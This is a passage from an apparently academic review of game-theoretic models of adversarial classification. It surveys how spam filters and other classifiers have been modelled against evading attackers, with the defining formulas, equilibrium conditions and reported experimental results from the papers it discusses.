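In the example, the message with "syntax" and "seminar" now looks more suspicious, because the sum includes the much more common spam without those words. This works only if the defender predicts the disguise exactly. If several pairs of words worked equally well, the defender would also have to know which pair the attacker would choose.

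A spammer who can gain 20 by spending 2 on a disguise would never send the original message undisguised, so the correction sets that message's probability under spam to zero. The new filter therefore classifies it as legitimate and passes it, even though the ordinary filter would have blocked it at odds of 100 to 1. An attacker who knew about the new filter could stop disguising this message and save the cost. The defender's final move is a best response to the attacker's, but the reverse is not true, so the two moves are not a Nash equilibrium.

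This also makes the defender vulnerable to mistakes about the attacker's payoffs. Suppose adding a word costs the spammer 15, but the defender thinks it costs 1. Adding two words would cost 30, more than the 20 the spammer could gain, so the spammer sends the original message. The defender lets it through, and would have done better with the ordinary filter. A defender who overestimates the cost leaves the original out of the sum for the disguised message, and may let the disguised message through instead.

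### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. They simulated three kinds of attacker. One could add up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each, another paid for added words by the character, and the last could only replace words with synonyms. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the two filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

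| Attacker's changes | Ordinary filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words, fixed cost per word | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

An attacker who could add words got all its spam past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter reduced the number of missed messages to about what it was without an attacker. It did less well against an attacker who used synonyms, but still caught about two thirds of the spam. On a second collection, in which more than half the messages were spam, the attacks made the ordinary filter's average payoff negative.

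The defender did slightly better using the adversary-aware filter against the word-adding attacker than using the ordinary filter with no attacker. Its average payoff per message, calculated from the error counts, was about 0.94 in the first case and 0.93 in the second. With the ordinary filter under attack, it was about 0.66. The ordinary filter wrongly blocked 2 legitimate messages, and the adversary-aware filter blocked none. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the attacker is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the filter can pass legitimate messages that merely look like undisguised spam. The same inference would let real spam through if the defender had the attacker's costs wrong.

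The experiment doesn't test that possibility. The simulated attacker has exactly the costs and gains that the defender assumes, and it tailors its changes to the filter that the defender expects it to attack. The figure of 93 therefore shows what the correction can achieve when everything the defender believes about the attacker is true. Results were only marginally worse when the filter learned from one collection of mail and classified another, but the defender still had perfect knowledge of the attacker's payoffs in that test.

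### Why the repeated game cycles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for several rounds. To keep the calculations manageable, they had the attacker go on treating the defender's filter as naive Bayes. After each round, the attacker trains a naive Bayes model on the latest messages and the filter's classifications of them, then works out the best disguise against that model. The defender bases its next correction on the same model.

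When the attacker can only add words, the two sides never settle, and the defender's payoff alternates between two values. Suppose the word "syntax" is rare in spam at first, so the model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker adds it to its messages, which makes it common in spam. The next model no longer treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, so the attacker stops using it. The word becomes rare in spam again, the following model treats it as a sign of legitimate mail, and the attacker goes back to using it.

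These players know all the payoffs. They cycle because each model covers only the latest round of mail and the attacker never uses what it knows to anticipate the defender's next change. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem doesn't explain this cycle, because it concerns players whose behaviour cannot depend on each other's payoffs.

The defender can stop the cycle by remembering earlier rounds. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016), the defender simulates the attacker, adds the disguised messages to its training data without ever removing any, retrains, and repeats. The process must end if the number of possible disguises is finite, and in the paper's experiments it took 5 to 20 rounds. When it ends, the filter's training loss is an upper bound on the lowest loss any filter could achieve on the same data against this attacker.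 The defender still needs a model of the attacker's costs to run the simulation, though Li et al. report that the method tolerates errors in the cost function.

### An attacker who asks

Lowd and Meek start with an attacker that knows its own costs and which features a filter might use, but not the filter itself. The attacker has one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. It can submit any other message and see whether the filter blocks it, for example by sending mail to a test account. They call this a membership query. Unlike with the response queries described earlier, the filter is already fixed, and the attacker learns a little more about it from each query.

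Let *f* be the filter and *w*(*x*) the cost to the attacker of sending *x* instead of its ideal message. The minimal adversarial cost, MAC(*f*, *w*), is the lowest *w*(*x*) among all messages that *f* passes. Lowd and Meek call a set of filters ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") under a set of cost functions if one algorithm can find a message with this minimal cost for every filter and every cost function in the two sets. The number of queries the algorithm makes may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. If the algorithm only guarantees a cost of at most *k* times the minimum, the filters are ACRE *k*-learnable.

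They prove two guarantees for linear filters, which add up weighted features and block a message when the total exceeds a threshold. Naive Bayes filters are one example.

Linear filters are ACRE (1 + ε)-learnable for any ε above zero if the features are continuous and the cost of changing each one is proportional to the size of the change. The attacker can find a disguise whose cost is as close to the minimum as it likes, although greater precision takes more queries.

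If the features are yes-or-no and every change counts equally, linear filters are ACRE 2-learnable, meaning the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. This holds even though determining whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, because the attacker can find a good disguise without reconstructing the filter.

Some filters are much harder to attack. Suppose a filter passes only two messages, and the attacker knows only the one that suits it less. Almost every other message it tries will be blocked, so it can only guess, and the number of candidates doubles with every added feature. The difficulty also depends on the attacker's preferences. An attacker that was indifferent between all messages would need no queries, because it could use the passing message it already had.

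Lowd and Meek tested the result for yes-or-no features on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In more than half the runs, the attacker's cost was within 17% of the minimum, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. When the attacker used a list of 23,000 English words, the median number of queries was 261,000 for the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 for the other filter. With lists of 1,000 words, the medians were between 9,000 and 25,000. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of the others in which the attacker found no feature that changed the filter's classification. The query counts are low by the standards of the theory, but an email provider might well notice a test account receiving 261,000 messages.

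*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the approach to filters for which either the blocked or the passed messages form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Reconstructing the region's boundary can take exponentially many queries, but an attacker can find a disguise that needs nearly the smallest possible change without that many, at least when the size of the change is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The attacker can therefore get most of what it wants while knowing very little about the filter the defender chose.

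### The payoffs that queries don't reveal

However many queries the attacker sends, it learns only about the defender's move, not the payoffs behind it. A naive Bayes threshold of 50.5 could come from a provider that loses 100 by blocking a legitimate message and 1 by missing spam, or from one whose losses and gains from correct verdicts are all half as large. The attacker also can't separate the effect of the payoffs from that of the share of spam in the training data using the verdicts alone, but it doesn't need to.

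Like the follower who sees *p* before moving, the attacker can respond to the defender's move without knowing the defender's payoffs, although it has to use queries to learn about that move. Lowd and Meek can therefore leave the defender's payoffs out of the model. But without them, the defender has no best response and the model has no equilibrium. Nelson and colleagues say explicitly that the classifier doesn't adapt during the attack, and describe the work of Dalvi and colleagues, in which it does, as complementary.

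Lowd and Meek leave open how well their attacker would do against a filter that the provider often retrains, or one whose classifications are noisy. A defender who chooses at random between Light and Strict filters would produce such noise.

The defender's best strategy can also depend on what the attacker knows. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) considers a classifier that may withhold its verdict on a limited share of queries. If the attacker already knows the classifier, the defender should withhold verdicts near the boundary between the two classes, where the attacker wants confirmation that a message will pass. If the attacker is still learning, this can be the worst choice, because each withheld verdict reveals that the boundary is near. The difference in the number of queries the attacker needs can be very large in the worst case, but it disappears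 for linear classifiers under some common data distributions.

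## 2008 to 2010: the attacker moves first without knowing the defender's payoffs

In Lowd and Meek's model, the filter stays the same while the attacker sends test messages, so the attacker can take its time. If the defender retrains the filter after every new wave of spam, knowing the current filter isn't enough, because the attacker needs a disguise that will still be worth using after the defender responds. Some researchers therefore modelled the contest as a Stackelberg game with the attacker as leader.

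In the spam example, suppose the attacker moves first and the defender chooses a filter after seeing whether the spam is disguised. As before, *c* is what the Strict filter costs the defender. If *c* is 3, the defender runs the Light filter whether or not the spam is disguised, so the attacker disguises it and earns 2. If *c* is 1, the defender responds to disguised spam with the Strict filter and the attacker earns nothing, so the attacker does better by switching to text messages, which earns it 1.

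An attacker who thinks *c* is 1 when it is 3 earns 1 instead of 2, and one who makes the opposite mistake earns 0 instead of 1. When the attacker moves first, it needs to know at least whether *c* is above or below 2, although it could ignore *c* when the defender committed first. The defender no longer needs to know *s*, the attacker's payoff from switching, because it responds to the spam it receives.

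### Each side knows the other's utility function

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, assume the attacker has this knowledge. In their opening example, malware sends spam from infected computers, and a detector raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails a day. The malware's author can avoid the alarm by sending fewer emails, but this reduces profit. If the defender lowers the threshold, the detector flags more innocent computers. At some point neither side gains by going further.

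In the general model, the attacker chooses a transformation *T*, which changes the distribution of bad objects (spam, for example) to *f*ₜ(*x*). The defender sees the new distribution and trains a classification rule *h*. Its payoff is

*u*_D(*T*, *h*) = −*C*(*T*, *h*),

where *C* is the expected cost of its classification errors. The attacker's payoff is

*u*_A(*T*, *h*) = ∫ *g*(*T*, *x*) *f*ₜ(*x*) d*x*, taken over all *x* that *h* classifies as good,

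where *g* is the profit from a bad object that gets through. A more drastic transformation usually leaves less profit. A spammer could send out a genuine call for papers and get it past almost any filter, but it wouldn't sell anything.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues solve the game by working backwards. Let *h*ₜ be the defender's best response to *T*. The attacker then chooses the *T* that maximises *W*(*T*) = *u*_A(*T*, *h*ₜ). This *T* and the defender's response to it form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players choose their best moves at every stage, including stages that the game never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats. In the spam example with *c* = 3, the provider might threaten to run the Strict filter if it sees any disguised spam. An attacker who believed this would switch to text messages, but the provider would have no reason to carry out the threat.

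*W*(*T*) rarely has a usable formula, because every transformation leads to a different classifier. The search instead retrains the classifier for each candidate *T*, draws a sample of transformed bad objects, and averages the profit, counting zero for those the classifier catches. It moves between candidates by simulated annealing, always accepting a better one and accepting a worse one with probability exp((*W*_new − *W*_current)/temperature). The temperature falls over time, so the search can escape a local peak early on but accepts fewer worse candidates later. With many attributes this takes too long, so Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues optimise the attack on each attribute separately as an approximation.

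They say that the players have "perfect information", meaning that each knows the other's utility function. The standard term for this is complete information, though their game also has perfect information because the defender observes *T*. They call the assumption "not unreasonable", since data are public in many applications and researchers can estimate utilities in some of them. They suggest measuring what a loan applicant spends to improve a profile, or how much traffic a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) gives up to stay hidden. If the penalties are uncertain, the defender can run the model with several values and compare the results.

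These examples all concern the attacker's costs, but in the game the attacker has to know the defender's costs, while the defender only has to see the transformed data and know its own. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues don't explain how a spammer would find out how much a provider minds losing legitimate mail.

### An attacker who misjudges the provider's costs

One of their simulations lets us calculate how much that knowledge is worth. The filter checks one feature, such as whether a message comes from a blacklisted address. Spam makes up 80% of the mail, and the feature appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages. The attacker chooses the probability *T* of removing the feature from each spam message that has it.

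Suppose first that the defender loses three times as much by blocking a legitimate message as by missing a spam message. The attacker's best choice is *T* = 19/32. The defender then blocks messages with the feature and passes the rest, letting through 67.5% of the spam. If the attacker removed the feature slightly more often, so much spam would lack it that the defender would do better to block all mail.

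If the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is six times as large, the attacker's best choice is *T* = 13/16. At that value, the feature is such weak evidence of spam that the defender lets all mail through.

The attacker's profit function is the same in both cases. A message that gets through earns 3 if it never had the feature, and less if the attacker tried to remove it. Under this function, the attacker's average payoffs with right and wrong beliefs about the defender are:

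| Real cost ratio | Attacker believes it is 3 | Attacker believes it is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1.19 | 0 |
| **6** | 1.19 | 1.59 |

An attacker who overestimates the ratio removes the feature so often that the defender blocks all mail, and the attacker earns nothing. An attacker who underestimates it loses only 0.40. An attacker who doesn't know which ratio is right can guarantee itself 1.19 by choosing 19/32, the safer of the two choices.

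The defender doesn't benefit from the attacker's mistake in the first row. If it loses 1 for each spam message it misses, it loses an average of 0.6 per message by blocking all mail. It also loses 0.6 at the equilibrium, because the attacker has raised *T* to the point where the defender is indifferent between the two rules. The calculation assumes, as it did for the commitment to *p* = 1/2, that the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, so a careful attacker would keep *T* just below 19/32.

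### Why the defender might want to know the attacker's costs

The defender can use the attacker's payoffs before the game begins, to decide which attributes to monitor. In another simulation, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues compare three attributes, each normally distributed with variance 1. Good objects have a mean of 1 on every attribute, and good and bad objects are equally common.

| Attribute | Mean for bad objects | Penalty for changing it | Error rate at equilibrium |
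|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3 | 1 | 16% |
| X2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 13% |
| X3 | 4 | 0 | 23% |

If nobody tampered with the data, X3 would be the best attribute, with an error rate of about 7%. But the attacker faces no penalty for changing it, so it ends up the worst. X2 does better than X1, even though its penalty is less than half as large, because it separates the two classes better before an attack. A defender who knew only how the data looked before an attack, or only the penalties, would choose the wrong attribute.

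Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues remark that the defender "sets the tone for the game" by choosing its attributes in advance. This in effect makes the defender the leader at this earlier stage. Because the attacker will respond to its choice, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, as does the provider who commits to a value of *p*.

They apply the method to loan applications retrieved from an online lender's website in February 2010. Applicants can lie about themselves, and the lender never checks some answers, such as whether they own a home. The cleaned data contain 5,850 applications, about half of them good and half bad. A naive Bayes classifier labels 89.95% of them correctly before any manipulation. If lying costs nothing, its accuracy at the estimated equilibrium falls to about 61%. If improving any of five attributes, including the credit score, costs the applicant $500 per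 level, accuracy is 72.28%.

Penalties of $300, $400 and $600 gave results close to this last figure, so in this case a rough idea of the attacker's costs was good enough. But the lies were simulated. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues chose the $500 penalty and set the applicant's gain equal to the average loan requested, about $8,979. They also built part of the bad class from applications the lender had removed, which they altered to look worse (for example, by cutting monthly incomes to a third). The experiment can't show whether real applicants face such costs or lie as the model predicts, but the lender has a reason to find out, since accuracy differs by about 11 percentage points depending on whether lying is penalized.

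### Four outcomes and two penalties

In 2009 and 2010, Wei Liu and Sanjay Chawla published two models in which the attacker moves first, which were supposed to require less knowledge. In the 2009 paper, they argue that the players don't need to know each other's payoffs.

It starts with a game tree that has four outcomes. The attacker either attacks or leaves its spam as it is, and the defender then either retrains the filter or keeps the old one. The attacker's gain depends on the defender's response. If retraining takes little work, the defender will probably retrain and the attacker will have wasted its effort. If it takes a lot, the defender may prefer to tolerate some extra spam.

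Liu and Chawla then replace the two yes-or-no choices with continuous ones. The attacker decides how far to move the features of its spam, and the defender decides how far to move the boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Their payoffs are:

- **Attacker:** share of spam missed − *α* × size of the change to the data
- **Defender:** accuracy − *β* × size of the change to the boundary

*α* is high for a spammer whose advertisement quickly becomes useless when altered, and *β* is high for a provider that finds it hard to adjust its filter. The game is general-sum because the attacker cares only about missed spam, while the defender's accuracy also depends on classifying legitimate mail correctly, and each side has its own penalty.

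Liu and Chawla use a genetic algorithm to find the attacker's best move. It starts with a collection of candidate attacks. For each one, the defender adjusts its boundary as its best response, and the algorithm calculates the attacker's resulting payoff. The algorithm keeps the candidates with the highest payoffs, combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones, and repeats the process.

### Does the attacker really not need to know?

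The defender doesn't need to know *α*, because it moves after seeing the altered spam and weighs accuracy against its own penalty for moving the boundary.

The attacker's genetic algorithm never needs the formula for the defender's payoff, but it does need the defender's best response to every attack it considers. These response queries give a leader everything it would have used the payoff function for. In the spam example, an attacker who tries both moves finds that the defender answers Disguise with Strict and Switch with Light. It can then choose Switch without knowing that *c* is 1. So the claim is true in the sense that response queries can replace knowledge of the payoff function, but the attacker can't find its best move from its own payoffs alone.

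Response queries are also more expensive than Lowd and Meek's membership queries, which take only one test message each. To make a response query, a spammer has to alter its spam on a scale that the provider notices, then wait for the provider to retrain. A genetic algorithm may need hundreds of such rounds. An attacker could instead simulate the defender on its own computer, as the researchers do, but the simulation needs a value for *β*. Anyone who runs it has to supply the very payoff that the attacker supposedly doesn't need. (A real provider might also hold back its response, if it suspected that the attacker was only testing it.)

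The attacker's best move still depends on *β*, although *β* appears only in the defender's payoff. In a simplified version of the game, the attacker moves its spam a distance *d*, and the defender can regain an amount *G* of accuracy by moving the boundary the same distance. Moving the boundary is worthwhile only while *βd* is less than *G*, so the defender leaves it in place once *d* exceeds *G*/*β*.

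Suppose half the mail is spam and all of it gets through unless the defender follows, so that *G* is 0.5, and let *α* be 0.03. If *β* is 0.01, the attacker has to move its spam a distance of about 50. That lowers its payoff by 1.5, more than the 1 it gains by getting all its spam through. If *β* is 0.1, a distance of about 5 is enough, which lowers its payoff by only 0.15. Without knowing *β* or observing the defender's responses, the attacker couldn't tell which case it was in.

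Liu and Chawla also tested the 2009 model on real spam. Such a test can show whether the search works on the messy distributions of real mail. But the messages record only what spammers sent, not how much a spammer lost by altering an advertisement or the provider lost by retraining, so the researcher still has to choose *α* and *β*. The test therefore can't establish that real spammers and providers play the predicted equilibrium, or that a spammer could find it without knowing *β*.

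### One payoff function for both players

Zhou and colleagues write that Liu and Chawla's 2010 model relaxes the assumption that both players know their opponent's utility function, and that "only the adversary's payoff function is required". This model doesn't need response queries because the game is constant-sum, so the attacker's payoff function determines the defender's.

The attacker in this model therefore needs no further information about the defender's payoffs only because they are assumed to be the opposite of the attacker's own. If that assumption is false, the attacker has a precise but wrong idea of what the defender wants.

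Liu and Chawla's payoffs are regularised losses, meaning that they combine the classifier's errors on the data with penalties for extreme choices. Let *J*(*u*, *w*) be the attacker's payoff when it shifts the spam by *u* and the defender chooses feature weights *w*. For every shift, the defender picks the weights that minimise *J*, and the attacker picks the shift for which this minimum is highest:

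max over *u* of [min over *w* of *J*(*u*, *w*)].

A constant-sum game is easier to work with than one with two separate objectives, but one odd consequence is that any effort the attacker spends on a disguise counts as an equal gain for the defender, even though a spammer's effort doesn't make an email provider better off. This is harmless when the attacker moves first, because the effort is already spent by the time the defender chooses, so it doesn't affect which weights are best.

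The defender's penalties are more of a problem. If the defender loses something by using large weights, the attacker gains the same amount, because the game is constant-sum. The attacker may then prefer a shift that lets less spam through but forces the defender to use larger weights. Similarly, if the defender's loss includes legitimate mail that it blocks, the attacker benefits when that mail is blocked. A saboteur might want this, but a spammer who is trying to sell something has little reason to.

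In the 2009 game, the penalty *β* appears only in the defender's payoff, and the attacker has to find out its effect. In a constant-sum game, *β* would also have to appear in the attacker's payoff with the opposite sign, so the attacker would know *β* from its own payoffs. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues treat the zero-sum game as a special case of their model with a minimax solution, and warn that planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic.

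### Is the attacker's problem concave?

The 2010 paper says that the attacker's problem is concave, citing the form of the payoff. If it were, the payoff would have no separate local peaks, and an attacker that improved its shift in small steps would reach the best shift. But the form of the payoff doesn't guarantee concavity. For a fixed filter, the attacker's payoff is the defender's loss, which is convex in the shift *u*, minus a penalty on *u*, which contributes a concave term. The sum can be convex, concave or neither, depending on how sharply each term curves.

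With logistic loss, the penalty can win. The loss on a spam message with score *z* is log(1 + e^(−*z*)), and its second derivative is never more than 1/4. A shift *u* changes the score by the product *w*·*u*, so the average loss curves upwards by at most ‖*w*‖²/4 in any direction, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. If the penalty is (*λ*/2)‖*u*‖², it contributes a downward curvature of *λ*. The attacker's payoff is therefore concave whenever

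‖*w*‖² ≤ 4*λ*.

For *λ* = 1 this means the weight vector has length at most 2, the same limit that follows from Liu and Chawla's constants. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the payoff may still be concave for somewhat larger weights. A filter with very large weights, whose scores change sharply when a message changes slightly, might not satisfy it.

Hinge loss is less well behaved. It equals max(0, 1 − *z*) for a spam message, so it is zero for scores of 1 or more and then rises in a straight line as the score falls. Suppose there is one spam message with a score of 3, each unit of shift lowers the score by 3, and the penalty is *u*²/2. The attacker's payoff is

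max(0, 3*u* − 2) − *u*²/2.

With no shift, the attacker gets 0. Small shifts make it worse off, because it incurs the penalty while the loss stays at zero. The loss begins to rise only after *u* = 2/3, and the payoff peaks at 2.5 when *u* = 3. An attacker who starts from the original message and tries only small changes will conclude that no disguise is worthwhile.

At *u* = 2/3, the slope of the payoff jumps from −2/3 to 7/3. The slope of a concave function never increases, so this payoff isn't concave. A larger penalty could remove the second peak but not the jump, because the penalty itself changes smoothly. The claim of concavity would still be wrong at *u* = 2/3.

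Liu and Chawla describe their solution as a Nash equilibrium, but a solution in which the attacker moves first isn't always one. In the spam example with *c* = 1, the attacker switches to text messages and the defender responds with the Light filter. The attacker would then rather go back to email and disguise its spam, but it can't, because it has already moved.

With logistic loss and a unique best response by the defender, the length of the final weight vector can show that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. At the attacker's best first move, the slope of its payoff with the final filter held fixed is zero, provided the shift isn't at the edge of the permitted range. A zero slope can mark a low point as well as a peak, but if the vector has length at most 2, concavity ensures that it marks the highest point. No other shift would then give the attacker a higher payoff, so the shift and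 the filter form a Nash equilibrium. If the vector is longer, or the loss is hinge loss, this argument fails, and it is necessary to check directly whether the attacker would want to move again. A search that stops at a local peak, as in the hinge example, may not have found the attacker's best first move.

Liu and Chawla tested the 2010 model on synthetic and real data, including spam and images of digits, and report that the classifiers it produced were more robust to later changes in the data. This is a good reason to consider using the method, but it isn't evidence that the solution is an equilibrium. A classifier trained on a plausible set of disguises may do better against later disguises even if no attacker would have chosen exactly that set. The test doesn't support the constant-sum assumption either, because a classifier can become more robust even if the model's assumptions about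 the attacker's motives are wrong.

### Attacking a black-box neural network

*Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries* (Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, 2021) later applied the attacker-first game to neural networks. The attacker wants an image classifier to confuse one category with another, such as the digit 3 with the digit 8. They can see the classifier's output but don't know how the classifier works or how its owner will retrain it.

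The attacker uses a variational autoencoder, a separate neural network that compresses images into lists of means and variances and can turn such lists back into images. The attacker alters images by adjusting these numbers. Its payoff is the classifier's error rate on the targeted category minus *λ* times the size of the adjustments.

Chivukula and colleagues drop the constant-sum assumption. In their model, the two payoffs add up to a constant plus *λ* times the attacker's cost plus the defender's cost of retraining. Solving for the defender's payoff gives the strange result that a higher retraining cost makes the defender better off. But the retraining cost has no explicit formula, and the algorithm never calculates it. The defender's payoff function is part of the game's description but is not used in the computation.

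The attacker doesn't make response queries either. It tests each candidate attack on the current network, and the defender retrains only after the attacker has chosen one. In Liu and Chawla's 2009 model, by contrast, the defender responds to every candidate before the attacker chooses. Chivukula and colleagues' attacker is formally the leader, but in practice it responds to the previous network, and the defender then responds to its attack. Neither player needs to know the other's payoffs to do this. However, the players may keep cycling and never settle, as in the spam example with *c* = 1.

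Chivukula and colleagues say the game reaches a Nash equilibrium when the attacker's payoff stops increasing. Their published pseudocode also ends the game once an improved attack pushes the error above a preset threshold, with a comment that the game has reached equilibrium. Neither rule checks whether the defender, or an attacker facing the retrained network, could still do better.

The attacks worked in tests on seven digits that the attacker tried to pass off as an 8. The error measure combines missed and false detections of the targeted digit. For the digit 3, the error rose from 1.54% to 54.74% under attack, and retraining the network on altered images reduced it to 5.11%. Across all seven digits, the retrained networks had errors between 3.58% and 6.44%, compared with 1.12% to 4.89% for the original networks on unaltered images. Retraining was less successful on photographs of faces,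 where errors remained between 9.57% and 26.53%.

The same manipulations produced both the new training images and the altered test images, so the retrained networks faced an attacker whose costs and methods matched those in their training. In one set of tests on digits, Chivukula and colleagues varied *λ* from 0.1 to 10, and retraining still reduced the error. But they changed *λ* for the training and test attacks together, so these results don't show how well a network would perform against an attacker whose costs differed from those its owner had assumed.

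## 2009 to 2012: separate objectives, with simultaneous moves or the defender first

A constant-sum model treats everything an email provider loses as the spammer's gain. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer objected in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* that the two sides' aims conflict but aren't exact opposites, since the provider may want its filter to have the lowest error rate, while the spammer wants revenue from advertisements.

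Brückner and Scheffer accept worst-case planning when the defender knows nothing about the attacker's interests, but they consider it too pessimistic when the attacker pursues its own profit. However, once the attacker has its own objective, the defender can no longer infer that objective from the defender's own payoffs.

### Two cost functions

Their prediction game uses costs, so lower is better. The defender chooses a list of weights *w*, and the filter blocks a message *x* if its score *w*·*x* is positive. The attacker changes each message *x*ᵢ into *x*′ᵢ. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. One version, which Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call Nash logistic regression, has these costs:

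- **Defender:** Σ *d*ᵢ log(1 + e^(−*y*ᵢ *w*·*x*′ᵢ)) + (*ρ*_D/2)‖*w*‖²
- **Attacker:** Σ *a*ᵢ log(1 + e^(*w*·*x*′ᵢ)) + (*ρ*_A/2*n*) Σ ‖*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖²

The first sum in each line measures how badly the filter's scores suit that player. The factors *d*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ set how much each of the *n* messages matters, so a provider can count an invoice more heavily than a newsletter. The last term in each line is a penalty, or regulariser. The defender's keeps the filter's weights small, and the attacker's is the cost of altering messages, so *ρ*_A has the same role as *α* in Liu and Chawla's 2009 model.

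The "attacker" here represents all senders, including honest ones. No sender wants to be blocked, so the attacker's payoff falls as the score of any message rises. The two players therefore disagree about spam but agree about legitimate mail, which a constant-sum game can't represent.

Brückner and colleagues argue that it is rational to play a Nash equilibrium of this game only if the players move simultaneously, each knows both cost functions and all available moves, each minimises its own cost, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. The spammer therefore has to know *ρ*_D, a setting inside the provider's training software, and the provider has to know *ρ*_A.

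### When an equilibrium exists

In the spam example with *c* = 1, the defender's best response jumps from Light to Strict once the attacker disguises more than half its spam. Because of this jump, the game has an equilibrium only if the players randomise. Brückner and colleagues rule out such jumps with conditions on the cost functions and the available moves.

The game is guaranteed to have at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises if its loss functions and sets of moves meet certain conditions. The loss functions must be smooth and convex, and the regularisers strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Each player then has a single best response to any move by the opponent, and that response shifts gradually as the opponent's move changes. Each player's set of available moves must also be bounded, include its boundary, and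 contain every point between any two of its members. A player then cannot keep improving its result by going a little further, and it can choose a compromise between any two moves.

The model allows a message to contain a fraction of a word, which a real email can't. Brückner and colleagues expect this will usually make the filter more defensive than it needs to be, though less defensive than a worst-case filter.

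### A newsletter with three equilibria

The existence of an equilibrium isn't enough. Suppose the only message is a legitimate newsletter with one feature, its formality, which starts at 0 and which the sender can raise or lower. Let *ρ*_D and *ρ*_A both be 0.2, and let both cost factors be 1.

If the filter counts formality as evidence of spam, with a weight of 1.18, the sender's best response is an informal newsletter, with a formality of −1.18. That weight is also the filter's best response to the newsletter, so the pair is an equilibrium, and each player's cost is 0.36. Reversing both signs gives another equilibrium with the same costs. In the third equilibrium, the filter gives formality a weight of 0 and the sender leaves formality at 0, and each player's cost is 0.69.

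Now suppose the provider expects an informal newsletter, while the sender expects a filter that favors formal ones. The sender writes formally, the filter penalizes the formality, and each player's cost is 1.75. Both know all the payoffs and both want the newsletter delivered, but they have prepared for different equilibria. The same difficulty arises in Osborne's game, where two players want to make the same choice. Brückner and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can be arbitrarily costly.

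### Conditions for a single equilibrium

To exclude these cases, Brückner and colleagues add three conditions.

1. The two loss functions must have the same curvature at every score. The logistic losses above satisfy this, because each is a mirror image of the other for spam and they are identical for legitimate mail. Brückner and colleagues call this a "crucial restriction".
2. The regularisers must be strong enough. If all messages count equally, *ρ*_D × *ρ*_A must be at least 1 in Nash logistic regression.
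3. Either the two players give each message the same weight, or the cost of altering one message must not depend on how the attacker alters the others.

The reasoning behind these conditions goes back to a 1965 theorem by Rosen. When they hold, and each player keeps adjusting its move in the direction that lowers its own cost, the paths from any two starting points get closer together, provided the players adjust at suitable relative speeds. The game therefore can't have two equilibria, because players who started at either one would stay there, and the distance between the two would never shrink.

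The regularisers help by keeping each player closer to a default, which is zero weights for the defender and the original messages for the attacker. If they are weak, each player mostly responds to the other, and the two can settle on different outcomes. A defender facing an attacker who loses little by changing messages must therefore regularise strongly. The defender chooses *ρ*_D, but it needs to know *ρ*_A to choose a high enough value.

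In the newsletter example, the product of the two parameters is 0.04. At either of the equilibria with a nonzero weight, the filter's estimated probability of spam must equal the square root of this product, or 0.2. That probability must also be below one half, because the sender has moved the newsletter to the side the filter classifies as legitimate. These equilibria therefore disappear once the product reaches 1/4. The theorem's condition is a product of 1, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary here.

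Brückner and colleagues found something similar with real email. They restarted their algorithms from random positions and always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held, and also when the product was as low as a quarter of the required value. With weaker regularisers, some runs didn't converge or moved towards different equilibria.

The 2009 paper had claimed uniqueness under a simpler condition, that one player's loss rises with the score while the other's falls. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, which used the eigenvalues of a matrix to show that it was positive definite, meaning that *v*ᵀ*Mv* is positive for every nonzero *v*. That step is valid only for symmetric matrices. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but *v*ᵀ*Mv* = −8 when *v* = (1, −1). The 2012 conditions replace the earlier theorem.

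When a game has a unique equilibrium, the players can't settle on different equilibria, but a player can't predict what its opponent will do from that alone. Aumann and Brandenburger showed that the players must also know something about each other's rationality and expectations.

### Finding the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues give two methods for finding an equilibrium. The first starts from any pair of moves and calculates how much each player could reduce its cost function by changing only its own move. The weighted sum of these reductions is zero only at an equilibrium. The method works out both players' best responses, moves part of the way towards them, checks that the sum has fallen, and repeats. The second method uses the slopes of the cost functions. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to correct the step from the original position. Each round takes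 less computation than in the first method, but the second often needs several thousand rounds.

A defender who runs either method is simulating both players, so it needs the attacker's cost function. The result about shrinking distances suggests an alternative in which neither player needs to know the other's cost function. If both players give each message the same weight and the conditions hold, they will approach the equilibrium by observing each other's current moves and gradually reducing their own costs. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, because the conditions select a limited family of games. But the provider and the spammers would have to adjust to each other repeatedly, and in the model they move only once.

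### Tests on email

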